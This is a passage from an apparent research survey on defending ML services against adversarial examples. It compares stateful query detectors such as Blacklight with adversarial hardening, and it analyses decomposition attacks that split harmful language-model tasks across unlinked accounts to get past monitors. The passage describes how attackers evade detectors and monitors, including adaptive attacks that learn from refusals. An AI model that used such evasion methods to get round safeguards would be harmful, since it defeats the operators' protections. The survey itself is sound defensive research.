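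None of this applies to stateful detection. The construction runs the detector on many neighbouring inputs and assumes that each output depends only on the input. A stateful detector's output also depends on earlier queries, and it is built to flag a search through close copies of one picture. A stateful detector also lacks the robustness that the theorem assumes, since it lets through a single adversarial example that resembles nothing in its records.

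The theorem also does not rule out filters that detect the search for an adversarial example rather than the finished example, such as one that recognises HopSkipJump's blended photographs. A transfer attack sends no such blends, so the defender must either harden the model or build a filter, which is about as difficult. This strengthens the case that a service with a good stateful detector still needs hardening.

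The detector in the theorem is also fixed before the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender train on each batch of incoming inputs before labelling them. In their theory, adding the option to reject lets such a defender tolerate changes three times as large, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable model. Their practical version scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best earlier method. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because rejecting an altered picture counts as a success. Training on every batch would be hard for a service that has to answer within seconds.

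Tramèr's proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and prompts to a language model have no agreed distance measure. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove a related limit, that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, so the model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't. The result assumes that such puzzles exist and concerns a model built for the proof, so it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. The theorem also doesn't cover a guard model with as much computing time as the main model, but operators usually want guards that need little compute.

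*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a result more favourable to active defences, broadly defined. It constructs tasks with many valid answers on which attackers with certain resources can defeat any fixed, published model, but not a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input. The tasks are artificial and the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, but the result shows that a service can sometimes defend itself at answering time against attacks that training alone couldn't stop.

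### Looking for similar queries

Let $H(x)$ be the list of numbers, or features, that a stateful detector stores for a picture $x$, and let $\tau$ be the distance within which it treats two lists as similar. Raising $\tau$ catches more attack queries but also flags more harmless ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false positive rate.

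In their model, the attacker starts from a natural picture and adds random noise $\delta$, with standard deviation $\beta$, to each of its $d$ numbers. This resembles the direction-finding queries of a typical search. The features must roughly preserve distances: the distance between two pictures' features is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the pictures. Let $M$ be the average distance between two natural pictures, $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ the false positive rate and $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ the detection rate. The bound, which Hooda and colleagues write with gamma functions, is then equivalent to

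$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \;\le\; \Pr\!\left[\, \|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}} \right].$$

If the threshold $\tau$ were much larger than $K_U M$, the detector would count most pairs of natural images as similar, so a given false positive rate $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ caps $\tau$ at $K_U M/(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$. Because the features preserve distances, the detector misses any query whose noise is larger than $\tau/K_L$. Together, these two facts prove the bound.

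This ceiling is weak because it allows almost perfect detection of the faint noise that attackers prefer. In CIFAR-10, noise with standard deviation $\beta$ has a length of about $55\beta$. For pictures that are 20 apart on average, with $K_U = K_L$ and a false positive rate close to zero, the ceiling on detection is therefore about 99% at $\beta = 0.35$ and 3% at $\beta = 0.37$. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise this strong would nearly hide the picture. The false positive rate hardly matters, since raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the permitted noise length by less than 1%.

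The measurements are more informative than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues tested the feature extractors of two existing detectors, one of them Blacklight, on large collections of images. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless images, and the trade-off worsened as the noise grew. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, both detectors did poorly once $\beta$ exceeded 0.01. The theorem sets a meaningful limit only at much higher noise levels, so the weakness must come largely from these particular features, and better ones might reduce it.

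Detection is also harder in practice than in the theorem, because the theorem's false positive rate describes a single pair of pictures, while a real detector compares each query with a whole database. If two unrelated harmless pictures match with a probability of one in a million, and matches are independent, about 63% of harmless queries would match at least one of a million stored queries. A service that pools its records across accounts to catch distributed attacks therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that checks each account separately.

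Larger noise helps an attacker avoid detection but gives the attacker less information about which small changes help, because the points tested are farther from the current picture. Hooda and colleagues measured how much the model's loss rose when an attacker followed directions estimated with different amounts of noise. At any given false positive rate, more noise lowered the detection rate but produced a less useful direction. An attacker must therefore balance progress against the risk of detection, and may need more steps to reach the same result.

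This doesn't prove that a good detector stops the search from converging. Hooda and colleagues give a theorem about the quality of the estimated direction, but its formula fails when the noise is very small. There, it implies that the estimate almost always has nearly the same length as the true gradient, but the estimate they define shrinks to zero with the noise. Their experiment tested single steps, not complete attacks against a detector that responds.

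The bound covers only detectors that compare queries in pairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises such comparisons because harmless queries can look alike by chance and adaptive attacks can tune their steps to stay just outside the threshold. A detector that examines the pattern of a whole sequence might do better. Lee and colleagues describe another alternative, flagging accounts that send many queries close to the decision boundary, but an attacker sending such queries may already be close to success.

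The bound does not depend on the protected classifier. Hardening the model doesn't make an individual query easier to catch, so it can help the detector only by changing the attacker's behaviour, for example by making the attacker send more queries.

### Harmless requests from unlinked accounts

Similarity between requests is little help in detecting an attack when the requests differ from one another and honest users make them too. Attackers of language models can split a harmful task into such requests, send them from separate accounts, and combine the answers on their own computers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied whether any monitor could stop this without refusing many honest users.

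The argument starts with two hypothetical worlds. In both, three accounts with no visible connection ask for pieces A, B and C, which together complete a harmful task. In one world, the accounts belong to a single attacker, who combines the answers. In the other, they belong to three strangers with unrelated projects. The wording, timing, order and account details are identical in both worlds, so a monitor that sees only this traffic and makes the same random choices must reach the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second.

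More analysis of the same traffic can't distinguish the two worlds. Similarity scores, summaries and even the model's draft answers are all computed from requests that are identical in both, so they come out the same. A monitor could still guess from experience that a certain combination of requests usually means an attack, but it can't be certain. How much harm this uncertainty does depends on how many honest users make similar requests and how they appear to the service.

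Sun and colleagues calculate this cost for an ideal monitor that knows exactly which piece each request supplies. At first the attacker gets one attempt per piece, and nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from honest requests for the same piece. Suppose 10 honest users ask for piece A, 20 for B and 50 for C. The cheapest way to stop the attack is to block everyone who asks for A, at a cost of 10 wrongful blocks. An operator who will accept only five on average can do no better than toss a coin and apply the block half the time, which lets half of the attacks through. For several tasks with no pieces in common, the lowest possible attack success rate is

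$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\},$$

where $B$ is the expected number of wrongful blocks and $D$ adds up the number of honest requests for each task's least requested piece. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, $D$ was 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of them. If the operator may block only 1%, the formula gives an attack success rate of 94%.

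Detection works much better when the monitor can recognise honest users. Suppose honest users who need piece A always come through the same established accounts, while the attacker uses a new one. The monitor can then block requests for A from new accounts and allow them from established ones. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests. Across random arrangements between the two extremes, the median attack success rate at a 1% limit was 80%.

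Retries make detection less effective even in the favourable case. A monitor that blocks only the first request from each new account fails as soon as the attacker asks again. If it keeps refusing, it also blocks honest newcomers who ask again. Each of these refusals adds to the wrongful blocks, so the monitor must apply its rule less often to stay within the 1% limit. The lowest possible attack success rate in this case therefore rises from zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

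These figures apply the 1% limit to refused requests. If it applied instead to honest jobs that never get through, a job refused sixteen times would count only once, and the limit on security would be the same for any number of retries. An operator willing to keep turning away the same few honest users could in theory preserve the favourable case.

The attacker can also learn between attempts, however. If the most successful way of presenting a piece gets through with probability $r$ each time, independently of earlier attempts, the chance of success within $R$ attempts is

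$$1-(1-r)^R.$$

With $r = 0.2$, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds 97% of the time. To prevent this, the monitor must refuse every version of at least one necessary piece, including versions from honest users. The monitor can't learn from its decisions as an attacker can, because a block doesn't reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm that saw only the decisions to allow or block reached an attack success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who didn't adapt.

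### A test of ten policies

To test practical monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 synthetic cybersecurity tasks. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and the attacker's own smaller model could complete it only after the service had answered the pieces separately. The tasks had 365 pieces in all, and 11,393 honest requests asked for the same functions in harmless contexts. Automated tests confirmed that the answers worked. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of these honest requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated everyday traffic.

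The ten policies were no defence, eight practical monitors, and one privileged monitor that had exact information about which piece each request supplied. The table shows results for tasks held back for evaluation, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
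| Three practical monitors over the 1% limit | 94–95% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Four other practical monitors | 100% | 0% |
| Privileged monitor with one record for all traffic | 0% | 22.3% |

The privileged monitor recorded which pieces of a task it had released and blocked any request that would complete the task. When all users shared one record, it mistook many combinations of requests from unrelated users for attacks. Keeping a separate record for each account meant that it blocked no honest requests, but attackers who used a new account for every piece always succeeded, because the monitor understood each request perfectly but could not link their accounts.

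The policies were also tested on 11 further task families that were not in the monitors' training data. When matched honest requests were plentiful, attacks against every policy within both limits succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always succeeded within two. When there was only about one matched honest request per attack request, two practical monitors stayed within the limits and held first-attempt success to 40% and 65%. These rates rose to 84% and 100% with five attempts.

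No one knows how common such matched requests are in real traffic, because public data don't show who combines answers. The practical monitors that relied on a language model as judge used a small one, with two billion parameters. A better judge might improve their results, but the privileged monitor's performance shows that better recognition alone wouldn't solve the problem.

Brown and colleagues had more success with a monitor that groups related conversations across accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, it caught 65.8% of distributed attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, compared with 55% caught by a standard monitor at the same false positive rate. However, their harmless traffic consisted of general coding and web tasks that were not chosen to match the pieces of the attack, so the attack conversations could share traces of their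 common purpose that ordinary traffic lacked. Sun and colleagues removed this advantage, and when they adapted the same design to their test, the settings that met their limits blocked nothing. Similarity across accounts can therefore help against attackers who leave such traces, but it cannot replace linkage against attackers who leave none.

Searches for adversarial images are easier to detect, since few honest customers send hundreds of noisy copies of one picture. For language models, the problem affects hardening as well as monitoring, because each piece of the attack is acceptable by itself and a model trained to refuse it would also refuse honest users who need it. Under the assumptions of Sun and colleagues, an operator could combine refusal training with a stateful monitor and still be unable to stop the attack without blocking too many honest users.

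The proposed remedies add information or constraints that request traffic alone doesn't provide. Linking requests to actors more reliably, through verified accounts, reputation or privacy-preserving credentials, would let the monitor keep one record per actor. The drawbacks are less privacy and more obstacles for honest newcomers.

Making new identities expensive would limit retries. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and each attempt needs a new \$10 identity, a task with four pieces, each requiring one success, costs the attacker about \$800 on average. That might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

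The operator can also control how people use the answers, for example by restricting powerful tools to authorised users or running generated code only in an isolated environment. These controls work best when the service carries out the task itself, and can do little about text or code that an attacker copies and assembles elsewhere.

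## Experiments that test each defence alone

Researchers have measured how often attacks succeed against the best hardened models and against a good detector, because proofs can't show this. Hardening has improved a great deal since 2017, but attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the pictures in the standard test. Some detectors have stopped every standard attack but failed against an attacker who learned from their refusals.

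### The best hardened image models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened image models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the model's weights. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, RobustBench records the lower score. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

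By this measure, the model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44%, and the leading model, from 2024, scores 73.71%. An ordinarily trained model scores zero. The leader's developers added 300 million synthetic pictures to the training data, 6,000 for every real one, which fits Tramèr's suggestion that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model first, and Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may be submitting fewer models, so this is weak evidence that hardening has reached a limit.

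The table compares leading hardened models with the most accurate ordinary model that Bunzel found for the same pictures. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Pictures and largest allowed change | Hardened model, unaltered pictures | Hardened model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
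| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The $\ell_2$ and ImageNet scores under attack come from AutoAttack alone and may be slightly too high. Both models use the MeanSparse add-on, and a CIFAR-10 model with the same add-on scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack fitted to it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

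The leading CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.3% of pictures without any attack, and attacks make it mislabel a further 20%, which is about 21% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. This success rate is for an attacker who has the weights and accepts any wrong label. An attacker who sees only labels, has a few thousand queries and needs a specific wrong label, such as "truck", should succeed less often, but the leaderboard doesn't measure this. However, an attacker may need only one success. If any one of five pictures is enough, and each attack independently has a 21% chance, at least one succeeds about 70% of the time.

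Hardening also affects every honest customer. The leading hardened model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures as the best ordinary model. That comparison overstates the effect of hardening, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared hardened CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points. That average includes many older models, and the leading hardened model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary model on the leaderboard. Even so, the loss is large compared with the 0.1% of harmless queries that the detector of Chen and colleagues was set to flag.

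### Defences that failed black-box tests

Some defences have looked strong only because of how researchers tested them. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A defence can hide the gradient without moving the decision boundary further from ordinary pictures. An attacker who has the weights and follows the gradient then fails, but a black-box attacker who doesn't need the gradient may still succeed.

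*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine recent defences, most of them published at leading machine learning conferences. The strongest attacker in the study had all the training images, labelled them by querying the defended model, and trained a substitute model on those labels. The study measured how many of the resulting adversarial examples each defence handled correctly. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended model by less than 25 percentage points.

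K-winner-take-all, a defence that hides the gradient by making the model's output jump in small steps, performed about as well as no defence or slightly worse. It scores only 7.4% on RobustBench. Another defence applied up to ten kinds of random transformation to each picture. With all ten, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 48%, and the model did worse than an undefended one against most of the attackers.

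The two more successful defences both flag suspicious inputs. In one, several classifiers each examine a differently transformed copy of the picture, and the system flags the input if they disagree. This improved results by up to 66.7 points but reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that flagging helps partly because a flagged query gives the attacker no label for training the substitute model. An active defence could therefore hinder some transfer attacks by refusing queries that the attacker needs for training.

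These results are of little use for judging current hardening because the study left out adversarial training. It also left out label-only searches, on the grounds that a little randomness in the model's answers defeats them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed a year later that a search can overcome such noise.

### Malware classifiers without query monitoring

Hardening is difficult for a different reason when the inputs are programs. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) studies classifiers that describe each program as a long list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the program has a particular feature, such as a permission, a library or a network address. The attacker alters a malicious program until the classifier calls it harmless. The altered program must still work, but it doesn't have to resemble the original, so there is no natural limit $\varepsilon$ on the changes the classifier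 should be trained to withstand.

The study used two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. It tested six models that were themselves defences, including an adversarially trained network and ensembles that combine the votes of several models, but none that monitored queries. An attacker who saw only the verdicts succeeded more than 70% of the time on average, and evaded some of the models every time. The most resistant model, an ensemble with a veto rule, let through up to about half of the attacks. An attacker who also had the training data did better, reaching a 100% success rate in many cases and usually needing no more than 100 queries.

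These six models were insufficient, but stronger hardening might have done better. Rashid and Such trained their hardened network on a fixed set of adversarial examples built against other models, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method creates new worst-case examples as the model learns. The study also had no undefended model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much any of the six defences helped. These rates may overstate the real threat, because the attacks altered lists of features instead of working programs. The researchers ruled out changes known to break a program, and earlier work had found that at least 60% of examples made under such rules ran as expected.

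### A detector that costs the attacker accounts

The detector of Chen and colleagues depends on its encoder, the network that compresses each picture, in this case to 256 numbers. They trained it on two kinds of pairs. One kind consists of a picture $x_i$ and an altered copy $x_p$, which might be rotated, shifted or brighter. The other consists of two different pictures, $x_j$ and $x_n$. If $E(x)$ is the encoder's output, the training loss is

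$$\|E(x_i)-E(x_p)\|_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2-\|E(x_j)-E(x_n)\|_2^2\right).$$

The first term pulls the copy towards the original. The second pushes the two different pictures apart until they are at least $m$ from each other, and Chen and colleagues set $m$ to $\sqrt{10}$.

When the average distance from a query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history falls below the threshold, the service bans the account and clears that history.

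Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries further apart. Chen and colleagues found that this benefit levels off at about 50 neighbours. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 varied pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm at their false positive rate of 0.1%. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate.

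Two label-only attacks tried to give a picture a chosen label with a change of at most 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$. The Boundary Attack, which walks randomly along the decision boundary, needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. NES, which estimates a direction from random samples around the current picture, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Both triggered one detection for every 51 queries, the maximum possible rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

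Both attacks nevertheless succeeded every time, because the attacker could continue from a new account after each ban. The detector lowers the attack success rate only if the attacker runs out of accounts. Abandoning each account just before detection would save few accounts, because 14,720 queries at 50 per account would still take 295. A more efficient attack that needs 1,000 queries would save far more, using up only about 20 accounts at one detection every 51 queries.

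Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising queries, for example by changing each picture's brightness. Every disguised version of NES that they report still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Heavier disguises often backfired because they made the answers less informative, so the attack needed more queries. Hooda and colleagues later analysed the same trade-off mathematically.

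### Blacklight and the attack that learned from refusals

Accounts are often easy to create. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) argues that fake accounts make Chen and colleagues' detector trivial to break. Blacklight (Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this weakness by keeping one record for all accounts.

Blacklight first rounds the picture's pixel values, so that very small changes disappear. It then computes a hash of each of the picture's overlapping segments, a short code that is always the same for identical segments. Up to 50 of these codes form the picture's fingerprint. If enough of them match those of an earlier query from any account, Blacklight rejects the new query. Looking up a code takes roughly the same time however many queries the system has stored. The operator clears the record about once a day, and Blacklight's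 developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

Refusing to answer lowers attackers' success rate much more than banning their accounts does. Li and colleagues reported that no standard attack succeeded against Blacklight, even with disguised queries, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this in their own tests. A detector can therefore be enough to stop a label-only search by attackers who don't adapt.

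Feng and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that uses each refusal to learn something about which queries the detector considers similar. They added it to six existing attacks and tested these against four detectors, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues. The detectors ran throughout and could refuse queries or ban accounts while the attacker was still learning. The success rate against the strongest detector had been near 0%, but the best adaptive versions reached almost 100% against each of the four detectors on several datasets. The success rate stayed high when they tried several changes to the detectors.

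This is the strongest experimental evidence that detection alone can fail against attackers who search by query. It also supports the argument of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues that an attacker can learn to evade a fixed rule. However, the attack relied on visible refusals and bans, so it doesn't show how well a detector that returned false labels would have done. Refusing queries can keep labels from an attacker who is training a substitute, but it can also help an attacker who is studying the detector.

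Lee and colleagues got less dramatic results in a smaller test, which applied the method to two attacks on Blacklight with 20 pictures from each dataset and up to 50,000 queries per picture. Neither attack succeeded on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, one succeeded on 35% of pictures and the other on 55%. The method's success seems to depend a good deal on the underlying attack, the dataset and the details of the set-up. Lee and colleagues also found a simpler way past Blacklight that needed far fewer queries.

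### Misdirection against malware

MalProtect, which Rashid and Such built to detect attacks on malware detection services, uses misdirection. When it flags a possible attack, it returns "malware", the same label the attacker would get if the classifier had detected the program.

MalProtect calculates several scores for each query. Some measure how closely the query resembles earlier ones from any account, and others measure how unusual it looks on its own. A small model combines the scores into a decision. Against an attacker who saw only verdicts, the highest evasion rate in any test was about 18%. Earlier stateful detectors, including an adapted version of the one by Chen and colleagues, allowed evasion rates above 60% in most cases. MalProtect usually detected an attack within two to seven queries. Against attackers who also had the training data, the highest evasion rate was about 20%.

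These results are for a combination, because every classifier behind MalProtect was itself a defence. The evasion rates with and without MalProtect show what the detector added to those classifiers, but not how it would perform in front of an undefended one.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from remembering queries, because Rashid and Such don't report an experiment that removed the history. The most influential score measures how badly an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, reproduces the latest query. Autoencoders do this poorly for inputs unlike those they trained on. MalProtect compares this error with values from the training data, so the score can be computed without a record of earlier queries and works much like a stateless filter.

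The MalProtect evaluation included an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence, tested on the two Android collections with one hardened network as the classifier. This attacker changed fewer features at a time and removed others to make the queries look normal, but did little better than before. The attack followed a fixed plan with one adjustable setting, so it was a weaker test than an attack that learns from the system's responses.

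### Confidence scores over time

Blacklight also has difficulty with harmless traffic that looks repetitive. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own detector on four types of query sequence. For each dataset, they used 100 sequences of each type, with 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned on similar traffic | New detector |
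|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one harmless picture | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive frames from a camera | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flagged almost every camera sequence. Tuning removed these false alarms, but the detector then missed about half of the attacks. The trade-off arises because Blacklight relies on similarity alone.

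The new detector therefore adds a second check. Once randomised fingerprints have identified at least 15 similar queries, it examines how the model's confidence in the label it gave the first query changes over the sequence. The service can see this confidence even if it returns only labels. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift as the attack progresses. Lee and colleagues expected no such pattern in harmless sequences. They apply the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, and flag a sequence if a pattern at least as strong would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

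In tests that hid attack queries among thousands of harmless pictures, the detector identified the attack after about 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In this set-up, HopSkipJump needs at least 20,000 queries against an undefended model, so the average detection came within the first 0.3% of the attack's queries.

The false alarm results are less certain than the zeros in the table suggest. Even if the test flags none of 100 camera sequences, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and a camera that sends thousands of frames a day would give it many chances to raise a false alarm. Confidence might also drift without an attack, for example as a car approaches the camera.

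The evidence on adaptive attacks is also limited. Lee and colleagues tested the method of Feng and colleagues only against the first stage of their own detector, the similarity check. Neither of the two attacks succeeded within 50,000 queries, but both also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that the new detector is stronger. The ImageNet result is more convincing because both attacks had some success against Blacklight there. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to hide the pattern in the confidence scores.

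### Attacks prepared elsewhere

A stateful detector can't detect an attacker preparing a transfer attack, because the preparation happens on the attacker's own computers. A low success rate for label-only searches is therefore no evidence that the detector protects against transfer attacks.

Some attackers query the service to label training data for a substitute, as in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues. But those queries can be ordinary, dissimilar pictures, which a detector that looks for close copies would miss. PRADA, a detector designed to catch model copying, instead checks whether the distances between queries follow the bell curve that its developers expect from honest users. When Rashid and Such tested it on malware classifiers, it flagged far too many harmless programs on nearly all of their datasets.

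MalProtect offers some protection against transfer attacks, probably because several of its scores don't depend on earlier queries. When Rashid and Such sent it traffic in which 10% to 90% of the programs were transfer attacks, it classified more than 90% of the programs correctly. However, these attacks were fairly weak. The methods came from other fields, and undoing any changes that would have broken the programs probably weakened the attacks further.

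Hardening results carry over to transfer attacks much better than detection results do. AutoAttack can use the target's own weights, so an attacker with only a substitute model should rarely do better within the same distance, provided that the target's measured robustness isn't due to gradient masking. The leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy of 73.71% is therefore a rough lower limit on its accuracy against transfer attacks of up to 8/255. An ordinary model has no comparable lower limit, even behind a stateful detector that detects every query-based search.

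## Experiments that test both defences together

Many studies test hardening and active defences separately. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran their label-only attack on hardened models in one experiment and against Blacklight in another, where a randomised version of the attack triggered no detections. Such tests give a success rate for each defence alone, but not for a service that uses both. Chen and colleagues tested the combination when they proposed it in 2019, and two later studies tested other pairings.

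### Detection with hardening against transfer attacks

To stop the transfer attacks that their detector misses, Chen and colleagues used a hardening method from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which corrects a flaw in a cheap form of adversarial training. The cheap form makes each training example in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x), y)\big).$$

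This raises or lowers every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, whichever should increase the loss according to the gradient of model $h$. If $h$ is the model being trained, it can reach a low loss on these examples without becoming robust. Its loss can curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient is a poor guide to which changes increase the loss, so the examples are weak. Tramèr and colleagues found this in an ImageNet model hardened with a similar one-step attack. The model mislabelled 26.6% of pictures when the attack used its own gradient, but 36.3% when it used the gradient of an ordinary model.

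Ensemble adversarial training picks $h$ at random from a pool that contains the model in training and several finished models. The finished models don't change, so training can't weaken their examples. Those examples are transfer attacks on the model in training. On ImageNet, the worst of 20 transfer attacks from models outside the pool caused an error rate of 44.4% on an ordinary model, 34.5% on one trained with single-step adversarial training and 27.0% on one trained with the ensemble method. The error rate on unaltered pictures rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The hardened models still failed against stronger attacks that used their weights, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test attacks that search by querying the model.

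For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained a model for 100 passes through the data, with adversarial examples generated from itself and three related networks under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. They then used a separate network trained on the same pictures to build two transfer attacks, one with the one-step method above and the other with a stronger method by Carlini and Wagner.

| Test | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
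|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered pictures | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| One-step attack, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, chosen label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

Hardening nearly doubled the errors on unaltered pictures but removed most of the threat from these attacks. If the success rates include pictures that the model mislabels anyway, the attacks added almost no errors. An attacker who needs a particular label but can use any picture would need about five attempts on average against the ordinary model and about 100 against the hardened one. The detector doesn't affect these attacks, so the table shows what hardening adds to a service that already has a detector. The test was fairly easy for the hardened model, though, because the attacker's network belonged to the same family as those in the training pool and one of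 the two attacks was the method used in training.

Chen and colleagues also repeated their query attacks on the hardened model, with the detector running and a limit of 200,000 queries. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 95% of targets, compared with 100% on the ordinary model. It averaged 19,928 queries instead of 14,720 and triggered 391 detections instead of 288. An attacker would therefore need about 36% more accounts, which fits the mechanism proposed for the strong reading. But the number of queries varied so much between targets that the increase is only about twice its standard error.

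Hardening reduced the success of the other query attacks more. The best version of NES succeeded on 17% of targets on the hardened model. On the ordinary model, the best version with simple disguises had succeeded on 55%, and one that disguised its queries with a neural network on 76%. A third attack queries the service to label 8,192 altered copies of the picture, trains a local substitute on them, and uses an adversarial example made on the substitute against the service. Its success rate fell from 14% to 5%, with 82 detections in both cases.

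These success rates can't fill all four cells of the comparison, because a ban doesn't stop an attacker who has another account. They show that the hardening helped a little against query-based attacks and a lot against transfer attacks, which is good evidence that detection alone was insufficient for a service that faces both.

### Noise with hardening against public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between the defences even more strictly. They trained a model to resist only transfer attacks from publicly available models and relied on other measures, such as monitoring, to stop query-based attacks. For CIFAR-10, they generated the training examples using four public models: an ordinary one, two hardened under different norms and one trained to handle corrupted images.

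They then tried 264 transfer attacks, one for each combination of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. Against the most successful attack, PubDef labelled 88.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 68.8% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design. On unaltered pictures, PubDef's accuracy was 96.1%, close to the ordinary model's 96.3% and far above the adversarially trained model's 85.3%. But PubDef's accuracy fell to zero against an attacker who had the model's weights, and to 8.8% after 1,000 queries by Square Attack, a search that uses confidence scores.

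Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to every query to protect against such searches. The noise treats harmless and suspicious queries alike, so it isn't quite an active defence, but it lets us compare models with hardening, noise, both or neither. The table gives the approximate share of otherwise correct answers that Square Attack changed within 1,000 queries, calculated from the published accuracies. The last column shows the share we would expect if hardening and noise each reduced the attack's success rate by the same proportion when combined as when used alone.

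| Model | Without noise | With noise | Expected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 25.8% | – |
| Adversarially trained | 21.1% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| PubDef | 90.8% | 10.2% | 23.5% |

PubDef's training does little on its own against this search, but when noise is also used, it cuts the success rate by more than half. Noise lowers the success rate by 81 percentage points for PubDef and 74 for the ordinary model, so this combination supports the strong reading on both the absolute and the relative measure. Ordinary adversarial training shows no such effect, as its combined result is slightly worse than expected. Whether hardening makes another defence more valuable can therefore depend on the type of hardening.

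The noise also reduced PubDef's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, but it barely affected the adversarially trained model.

These tests used a standard attack that did not account for the noise. *Dashed Line Defense* later retested the same noise defence on ImageNet with versions of Square Attack that sometimes accept a worse picture or reverse direction when progress stops. With the heavier noise, none lowered accuracy more than 0.2 points below the standard attack's result. The reversing version did cut accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2% against a defence that distorts the scores. However, none of these versions repeated queries to average out the noise.

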